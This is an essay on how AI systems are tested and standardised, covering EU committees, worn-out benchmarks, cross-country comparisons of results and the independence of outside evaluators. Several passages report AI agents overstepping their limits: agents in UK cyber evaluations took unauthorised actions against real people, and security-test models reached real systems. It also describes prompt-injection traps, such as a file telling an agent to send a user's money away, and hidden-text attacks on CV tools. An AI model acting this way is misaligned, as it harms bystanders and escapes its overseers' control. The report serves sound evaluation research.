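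The Commission makes a reasonable case for committees with many industry experts. Turning a legal duty into a test requires people who know how the systems work, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. Those companies will also be the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory proposed adopting the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every provider of AI systems. It also pointed out that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards.

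The Commission's argument against publishing more documents is weaker. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts or minutes because a draft has no legal effect yet, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

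Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their standards, and that it is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters for measures with such a large role in carrying out EU law, and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission doesn't have to follow. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

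The Commission can keep its industry experts and publish who employs them, so that readers can judge whether a lenient clause came from people who would benefit from it. Publishing minutes may make experts speak less freely, but it would do little damage to sales, since companies buy the finished standard and not the minutes. Openness matters most when a committee writes acceptance criteria, because those determine how much harm rejected applicants or patients must bear.

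### Why tests wear out

A committee's work continues after publication, because a test can quickly stop being useful. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is an extreme example. When its most difficult set, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated the best models. ISO/IEC's red-teaming document spent longer than those 14 months in preparation.

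Epoch had revised Tier 4 in the meantime, so the two percentages don't come from exactly the same test. The revision can't explain a rise of more than 90 points, but a smaller change would be hard to interpret. A standard should number its editions, and every report should give the test edition, item set and judge version.

When drafters replace test items, they can make scores on the two editions comparable by running both editions on the same systems. Suppose several CV tools average 84% on the first edition and 76% on the second. The new items are then about eight points harder, and a tool that scores 80% on the second edition would have scored roughly 88% on the first. The estimate is imprecise because the gap may differ between tools and shrinks as scores approach 100%. It is still better than comparing raw scores, which would make the tool that scored 80% look worse than the first-edition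 average of 84%.

How to handle a saturated test depends on its purpose. If buyers use it to rank products, it needs harder items. If it checks for a known hazard, a perfect score from every product is good news, and drafters should keep the test because a later release may bring the fault back. If it tests for a dangerous capability, developers use low scores to argue that a model can't help someone build a weapon. Once a model scores near the top, that argument no longer holds, and someone has to either find a harder test that the model fails or assume that it has the capability.

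### Private items and NIST's blind tests

Scores can also rise because the answers have leaked. Items that appear on the internet may end up in a model's training data, and developers may practise on them deliberately. Say that a test has 1,000 items and 200 have leaked. A model that gets all the leaked ones right and 70% of the others will score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

Testers can detect a leaked test set by adding new items of the same kind and difficulty. If the model scores 76% on the old set and 70% on the new one, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, they should suspect a leak and retire the old set.

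Keeping test items private delays the problem. MLCommons keeps its official AILuminate prompts secret for this reason, and in July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs entirely on hidden data. According to NIST (2026), one group of participants supplies original datasets that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on them, and another group submits models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and publishes their names and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

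The data owner learns how leading models do on its own problem without building a test system, and the developer learns how its model compares with others on identical data. Both would struggle to get these results alone. A group of hospitals could contribute patient records and a sepsis task, if privacy law allowed it. NIST protects what it receives as controlled unclassified information, an American category for sensitive government data.

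AITE is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and its first phase will take only a few more of each. The tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so they don't cover hiring, welfare or dangerous capabilities. Taking part is voluntary. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that a published score isn't an endorsement. The programme will have to grow a lot before a standard can rely on it, but the arrangement is worth copying.

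Outsiders can't check the quality of hidden test items. Chouldechova and colleagues could identify harmless requests among a benchmark's "harmful" prompts only because they could read them. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of current items and release the rest once they are no longer in use, so that critics can at least check later whether the old scores were meaningful. Testers also need to consider where the model runs, because sending private items to a model on the provider's servers gives the provider a copy of the test.

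### Revising a standard after an incident

New incidents can make a test outdated faster than leaks do. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations, and it paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute then tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring while tests run, and reconsidered how it designs the evaluations and their environments. It was able to resume most of the work by the start of October, though it planned further changes.

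An institute that runs its own tests can act within weeks, but revising a formal standard takes too long when a test is found to be unsafe to run. ISO/IEC reviews a technical specification within three years of publication, and any change then goes back through drafting and a vote. In Europe, a revised harmonised standard must also be assessed again and cited by the Commission before it creates a presumption of conformity.

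Drafters can reduce the problem by separating the parts that change slowly from those that change quickly. The hazard, the definition of failure and the reporting rules belong in the main text. Attack types, test items and the list of past incidents to replay can go in a register that a small group updates several times a year. ISO does something similar with its country codes, which a maintenance agency amends without reopening the whole standard.

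The group would need a duty to act as well as permission. If a system that passed the test later causes a serious incident, the group should find out within a fixed time whether the test left out the hazard, used unrealistic conditions or set the limit too low. It should then run the amended test on the system that failed and on several others, as with any new requirement. Providers need to know how long an old pass remains valid. A few months may be reasonable when the amendment covers a new way of hiding text in a CV, but not when it covers a flaw that is already injuring patients.

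A small group that can change a test quickly could also weaken it, with even fewer people watching than in JTC 21. It would be safer to let the group add items and attacks on its own authority but require a vote of the full committee to relax a pass mark. The group would also have to publish its members' employers and its reasons for each change.

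## Making results comparable across providers and countries

Two testers can follow the same standard and still get different results. In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. On one test, their scores differed by more than nine points.

The exercise was a trial run for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The group published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* under its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

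| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, corrected from 89.9% | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The two gaps have different causes. In the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how the software picked out the final answer. Singapore then corrected its score.

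In the reading test, the American team spent more time on its prompts, so it measured what the model could do with careful instructions, while the British team measured what it did with basic ones. Neither team made a mistake, and both are reasonable things to measure, but a buyer who saw the scores under two different model names would probably conclude that one model was better.

### What has to match

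Two results are comparable only if they match in the system tested, the effort spent on elicitation (bringing out what the model can do), the scoring and the report. The Network's later tests of AI agents give some idea of how much each matters. All nine members other than the US took part and published the results on 17 July 2025. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the main aim as improving test methods rather than ranking models.

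*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the exercise. In the half that dealt with hacking, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level tasks and 79 easier ones. They agreed on a baseline with ten attempts per task, then each varied different settings.

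A system's name and version don't fully identify it. When the testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier exercises fell by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because two of its other settings already limited the randomness. So two reports that both list "temperature 1.0" may describe quite different conditions. Companies that host the same open-weight model can also compress it differently or limit how much text it can read.

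The effect of elicitation is hard to predict, so testers can't assume that a difference in effort is harmless or that more effort always raises the score. Doubling the computing budget for each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text), barely helped Model E on the harder exercises. On the easier ones, scores were lower with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, falling from 67.5% to 62.0% for Model E and from 56.5% to 55.6% for Model F, although an analysis of all the settings together found no significant effect of prompts. In the pilot's reading test, the prompt that included step-by-step reasoning had produced the highest score.

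The scoring rule can matter even more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier exercises in some of its ten attempts but not in others. All 45 count as solved if one success is enough, but none do if the model has to succeed every time. The same transcripts would produce two scores 57 percentage points apart (45 / 79), and a report could present either as the "share of tasks solved".

Faults in a test can affect two models differently, even when both receive identical files. The instructions for one exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model might have worked around many of these faults, so some of the failures were due to both the model and the test.

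Providers have to report the same details about their tests so that readers can check whether the results are comparable. If one provider publishes its settings, prompts and scoring rule and another publishes only a percentage, readers can't tell whether the two results measure the same thing.

### Identical scoring, different prompts

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under this guidance, testers should always score outputs in a comparable way, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. But they may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about its abilities.

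A standard that requires identical prompts favours whichever model those prompts happen to suit. If testers can tune prompts for each model instead, the score also depends on how much effort they put into tuning. Providers have much more reason to make that effort on tests of useful skills than on tests of dangerous ones.

A standard can avoid much of this problem by fixing the effort testers spend on each model instead of the wording of the prompts. It could set the same limits on prompt revisions, computing budget and working hours for every model. For ordinary use, requiring a common prompt that resembles what users write makes sense. For dangerous capabilities, testers should look for the best prompt for each model, since a determined attacker would. A report could include both scores, and a large gap between them would show that the result depends heavily on prompting.

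Testers who tune prompts also need to keep the questions they tune on separate from those they report results for. The Network suggests dividing the items into three sets: two to five items for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 1,000 items, the final score might rest on only 250. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for the full set. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with a large set could use far fewer items for tuning.

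The document covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results.

These omissions matter for high-risk systems. A test for hidden instructions in CVs is a red-team test, and a name-swap test measures how a tool tends to behave, so neither falls within the guidance. The document also doesn't settle how to give two red teams equal time, skill and access, which tools and surroundings two agents should have, or how large a difference between two scores must be before a buyer or regulator should act on it, so testers could follow every recommendation and still disagree about what their results mean.

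The Network plans to cover agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Agents in nine languages

The other half of the agent exercise tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's money to a third party. Members translated 156 tasks and the simulated tools the agents used from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

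A larger, closed model passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. A smaller open-weight model passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of about 23%. The pass rate was slightly higher in English overall, at around 40% for the two models together, but this didn't hold for both models or for every kind of task.

Most of the gaps between languages are too small to interpret. For a pass rate near 40% on 156 tasks, the margin of error is almost 8 percentage points either way, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once. Faults in the translated tools added noise. Sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the tool, so the tool stopped working.

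The pass rate also combines safety with competence, because an agent can fail a harmless task when it can't operate a tool. In English, roughly 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. So a pass rate of 23% doesn't mean the agent did something harmful in the other 77% of cases, and an agent that uses tools badly can look more dangerous than it is. Seah and colleagues recommend separate results for each kind of task.

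Singapore ran the main tests in every language. This removed differences between laboratories from the comparison, but it also means the exercise can't show whether another laboratory would have got the same pass rates. South Korea did run variations and found that temperature made no significant difference to how safely the larger model behaved. That contrasts with the large drop for Model E in the hacking exercises, so testers can't assume that a conclusion about settings from one kind of test applies to another.

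Most members have run models in at least one of the joint exercises, but their roles have differed a lot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records who did what in the Network's three published exercises and shows that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and annotated results in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. It depended on other institutes to produce the results.

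### Why a translated test is a different test

The Network's fullest evidence on translation comes from an earlier exercise led by Singapore and Japan in the months before February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, though testers used only part of it in some languages.

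On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and all within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Some individual tests showed much larger gaps. When Japan's institute ran the prompt injection tests itself, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

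Such gaps may reflect changes in the test as well as differences in the model's safety. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death. Britain protects works for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is still under copyright there. A model that printed the whole text would violate copyright in Britain but not in Canada, so the prompt no longer tests for copyright violations in Canada.

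Single words can have the same effect. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, although people might well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

What counts as harmful also depends on local conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, gives an example from biology in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). If a country has few controls on who can buy biological materials, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help.

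Models don't always answer in the language of the test. One of the two models answered Telugu prompts in English more than 75% of the time. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. A score labelled "Telugu" may therefore mostly measure English responses that many Telugu speakers can't read.

Using the same automatic judge in every language doesn't make the scoring consistent, because its agreement with human reviewers varies by language. In the Japanese tests on crime, privacy and intellectual property, reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 responses unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those. For the other model, it flagged 11 of the 30 that reviewers found unacceptable. Using the judge alone would have given failure rates of 10.3% and 2.8%, instead of the reviewers' 20.3% and 7.5%. Across all the tests, the judge and the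 reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese labels and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages.

Automatic judges can also err in different directions in different languages. In the agent exercise, the two automatic judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Relying on them would have made the agents look worse in Mandarin and better in most other languages. Comparing results between languages therefore requires the same scoring criteria and similar scoring accuracy, and testers need to check that accuracy separately in each language.

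Human reviewers are an imperfect reference. Most languages had few reviewers, and Telugu and Farsi had one each. A French and an English reviewer also disagreed about two answers with nearly the same content, because only the French reviewer thought the instructions were detailed enough to follow.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends having native speakers with expertise in the risk write tests from scratch. This avoids awkward translations and can reveal harms that have no English equivalent. However, a Korean test and a French test written separately may differ in difficulty, so their scores wouldn't be comparable. The best compromise is probably to translate a core of items whose meaning and legal status are the same everywhere, add a local set for each country, and never combine the two into one score.

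### Carrying a result across a border

Suppose a company has tested its CV tool in Singapore and wants to sell it in Germany. Repeating every test would be expensive, but German buyers need a reason to trust the original results. Other industries have several ways to deal with this problem, and AI has early versions of some.

The simplest way to make results comparable is a shared reporting template. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, doesn't prescribe a form, but in its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* it asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals in almost all reports. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right could plausibly have a true rate between 74% and 89%, so a rival's score of 87 doesn't prove that the rival is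 better.

The guidance also tells evaluators to keep dangerous material, attack details and some test items out of public reports. They can give the sensitive parts to developers or trusted government bodies instead. A foreign buyer will usually get the public version, which may not have enough detail to repeat the test.

The Network's American member has published a report template, but the members haven't agreed how flexible templates should be, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A rigid form would make reports easier to compare but may fit some tests badly, and ISED warns that it could encourage gaming. A short compulsory list would be a good start: version, settings, number of attempts, scoring rule, sample size and margin of error. Evaluators could add whatever else their test needs.

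Another tool is the interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories test the same thing to find out whether their results agree. Medical laboratories do this routinely. An organiser sends each of them part of the same blood sample and compares every result with a reference value:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / expected spread

A z-score beyond 3 in either direction normally means that the laboratory has to look for a mistake. Suppose that the reference value for the maths test in the pilot had been 96.0% with an expected spread of one point. Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of (89.9 − 96.0) / 1 = −6.1, and its corrected result a score of 0.2. (The reference value and spread are invented.)

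AI has the Network's exercises, but nothing as regular as this. The method also requires everyone to agree on a procedure first. A blood sample's cholesterol level is the same whoever measures it, but the "right" score in the pilot's reading test depended on which prompts the institutes wanted to test. The Network seems to have learned this quickly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members agreed on all the prompts before the hacking tests that accompanied the multilingual exercise, which made the review faster.

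The most dangerous capabilities will be the hardest to compare in this way. The Frontier Model Forum points out that export control laws may cover test questions about weapons and restrict who in other countries can see them.

Tables that map one standard to another, often called crosswalks, already exist for AI. In 2023, NIST and Singapore published one between NIST's AI risk management framework and Singapore's AI Verify. A crosswalk can save a company from documenting the same process twice. But it matches requirements rather than results, so finding "fairness testing" in both columns doesn't mean the tests use the same groups, measures or limits.

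Mutual recognition goes furthest toward making results comparable across countries. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the US, approved American bodies can assess telecommunications equipment against European rules, and approved European bodies can assess it against American rules. Each side keeps its own rules and accepts that the other's bodies are competent to check equipment against them. Laboratories also benefit from an international arrangement between accreditation bodies, which formally recognise that testers are competent.

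No government agreement of this kind appears to cover AI test results yet. Article 39 of the AI Act allows for one, since it lets assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies. Companies can already show an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to customers abroad, but the certificate doesn't cover a product's test results.

An agreement on AI would need tests defined precisely enough for a foreign laboratory to repeat, and most available standards don't yet provide them. It would also need lasting political support. Swiss medical device makers lost easy access to the EU market in May 2021, when Switzerland and the EU failed to update their agreement for a new EU law. The Network is also partly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American member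 will use the discussions to advocate for US interests. China isn't a member, although its companies make the best open-weight models.

### Two published results compared

A buyer comparing two providers often has only their published results. In an invented example, both providers sell CV tools and report how often hidden text in a CV raises an applicant's rank. Provider A reports 4% (24 of 600 CVs) and Provider B reports 9% (54 of 600).

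| Check | Provider A | Provider B | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Current release, default settings, upload filter on | Current release, upload filter off | No |
| Elicitation | Twelve fixed wordings, one upload per CV | Testers reworded the text after each failure, up to five uploads per CV | No |
| Scoring | The altered CV enters the top five of 40, and the original doesn't | The same, but for the top ten | No |
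| Language | English | 300 English and 300 German CVs | Partly |
| Report | Gives settings and sample size, but not how many wordings the testers tried and rejected | Gives all of this and shares its logs with buyers | Partly |

The published percentages can't be compared. B's tool faced more persistent attackers and ran without its filter, and B used a looser definition of a successful attack. All three differences would tend to raise B's figure.

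Because B shares its logs, the buyer can remove some of the differences:

- all CVs and all uploads, top ten: 54 of 600 = 9%
- English CVs only: 24 of 300 = 8%
- first upload only: 12 of 300 = 4%
- top five instead of top ten: 9 of 300 = 3%

B now has a rate of 3% and A has 4%. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 percentage points either way, even if every CV counts as an independent test, so the figures don't establish which tool is better. The tests also still differ in two ways. B's filter was off, which probably made it look worse, and its first wordings may have been weaker than A's twelve, which would make it look better. The buyer should disregard A's apparent lead but shouldn't conclude that B is better.

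If the choice matters enough, the buyer can get a better comparison by asking each provider to run both sets of wordings on its own tool, with its filter on, one upload per CV and the top-five rule. If one tool did clearly better on both sets, the buyer could reasonably prefer it. If each tool did better on its own provider's set, the providers have probably tuned their tools to their own tests, and someone other than the providers should write a third set.

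## Deciding who may run the tests

A buyer who wants a third set of test wordings, written by neither provider, has to find someone to write and run it. That could be a firm the provider pays, an independent non-profit or a government institute. Most CV tools will probably not be tested by any of them, since EU law lets providers check their own tools.

| Tester | Access | Competence | Conflicts of interest | Power to publish |
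|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Complete | Knows the product best, but may overlook its own mistakes | Earns money from the product | Decides for itself, apart from what the law requires |
| A firm the provider pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies widely | Wants the next contract | Usually needs the client's consent |
| An independent non-profit | Whatever the provider agrees to | High in a few specialised subjects | Donors, friendships, future jobs and future access | Negotiated, often with redactions |
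| A government institute | Mostly through voluntary agreements | Depends on its budget and staff | Political pressure and national interests | Decides for itself, unless its government intervenes |

Providers' own checks are useful because outsiders can't see some failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Someone testing the public models wouldn't have noticed the missing filters.

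But providers also miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for security tests in which its models had reached real systems, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later came across more transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling files for METR, a non-profit evaluation group. METR hadn't spotted the gap, but Anthropic might not have spotted it either if it hadn't been preparing files for an outside group.

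A paid firm has skills that a small provider lacks, but the provider chooses the firm and usually decides who sees the result. This can mislead buyers even if every firm is honest. In the earlier example of a test with a 1% limit, a system with a true failure rate of 1.2% passed about a third of the time. If its provider hires three firms and each runs its own 1,000 independent tests, the chance that at least one firm passes the system is

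1 − (2/3)^3 = 70%

The provider can then publish that report and keep the others private. A standard could prevent this by requiring testers to register each test before it starts and to publish the result whatever it is.

Non-profits avoid some of this pressure. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work there in autumn 2026, though it accepted free use of models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

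Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to refuse the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Disclosure lets readers allow for the social ties, but it doesn't make METR's access more secure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators in general often get limited access, limited information and little time.

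A government institute is freer to publish bad news than a paid firm. When the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, it exposed a weakness in its own set-up as well as the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of 43 runs. A paid firm would probably have needed its client's permission to publish either finding.

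### Who would count as qualified

The EU's AI Office, the AI Evaluator Forum, the Federation of American Scientists and the British government have proposed ways to get better outside testers. They broadly agree that testers should have relevant expertise and be independent of the provider. They differ more on who should pay and what testers may publish.

The AI Office wants to score outside evaluators of general-purpose models with systemic risk on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a workshop report in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls for domain expertise, evaluation skills and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants suggested ways to score financial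 and management independence, which is probably the hardest part. A score can at least treat a firm that gets 5% of its income from one provider differently from one that gets 80%.

The AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter signed by more than 100 people, in September 2026. It concerns outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like that of its senior risk staff. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. An ordinary fee for the evaluation seems acceptable. The letter also calls for several evaluators per company and protection against retaliation. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that would get more work under these conditions, which is a reason to look closely at the details.

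In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard on independence, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could be negotiating a well-paid job with the company while writing the report on it. He also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. The funding requested in the letter would continue after an unflattering report, which helps, but a company can quietly choose someone else next time. A ban on joining the tested company for a year or two would deal with the job offers, but it would also put off some recruits.

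The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign one to each job, and fund them through fees from companies that opt in. Those companies would no longer choose their own evaluators, so they could not hire three firms and publish only the best result. However, because participation is optional, the companies with the most to hide may never join.

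Britain's approach was to build up a market for AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which dates from the previous government, counted over 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third parties made up a relatively small part of that market. More firms would mean lower prices and more expertise, but if AI providers choose their own testers, competition could also reward the most lenient ones.

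Under the Forum's terms, evaluators keep full editorial control over what they publish and may release both findings and evidence. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and may do so only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. None of the Federation's four main recommendations is about a right to publish, and the AI Office's scores would rate the evaluator rather than its contract. An accredited tester with a high score could therefore still sign an agreement that lets the provider suppress its report.

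### Why accreditation is difficult now

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that a tester or certifier is competent to do a particular job. In established fields, assessors visit a laboratory, examine its equipment and records, watch staff run a test, and compare its results on known samples with the correct ones. The recognition covers only the tests the laboratory has shown it can do, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water can't use that accreditation to approve toys.

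A similar check would work for hidden text in CVs. An assessor could give the tester a tool with 20 planted weaknesses and count how many the tester finds. The assessor could also compare the verdicts of the tester's automatic judge with those of human reviewers.

For many other AI tests, nobody has settled what the correct result is. The American and British institutes' scores on the same reading test were far apart but equally legitimate, so an assessor would have had no grounds to fail either. Accrediting testers for a test like that would mostly mean checking paperwork. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe current evaluation practice as thin and say it relies heavily on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests that reveal little about real-world performance. Accrediting testers against those methods now would give providers a reason to keep using them.

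Accreditation bodies could start with narrow tests whose methods are fairly stable, such as swapping names on job applications to check a hiring tool for bias, and let each accreditation expire after about a year. For the most capable models, it makes more sense for now to judge each evaluator on its published work and the terms of its access to the model.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

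METR worked at Anthropic under two quite different sets of terms in 2026. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in February. METR reviewed that claim using only the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

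METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The public version also left out examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore have got too favourable an impression, and those who also read METR's review still can't examine the examples.

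Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff got nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

The first large study from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential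 information that could help other developers move faster.

That is a plausible reason, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Applying the Forum's conditions might not have made much difference, since they also allow redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety. Readers learned more from this study than from the October review, but had to take more of it on trust.

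One remedy is to have an outsider check the redactions. METR had done this in March for an earlier Anthropic report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the five redactions in the public version against four criteria. When the company removes METR's own evidence, a second evaluator or a regulator would have to check the redactions.

OpenAI's terms have a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements the company signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. This protects readers from office gossip but makes it harder to report a warning that exists only in an employee's memory.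 OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes them but thinks they fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### A government centre that stopped publishing

Government testers have different problems. The US Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported on 8 November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office and that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

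The claim about the reporting arrangement rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The halt in publication is better established, because Congress was already asking about it in August. That timing also makes it hard to blame the halt on the newer arrangement, and the story doesn't establish what caused the halt. The centre also lost two directors within months, has had no permanent leader since, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

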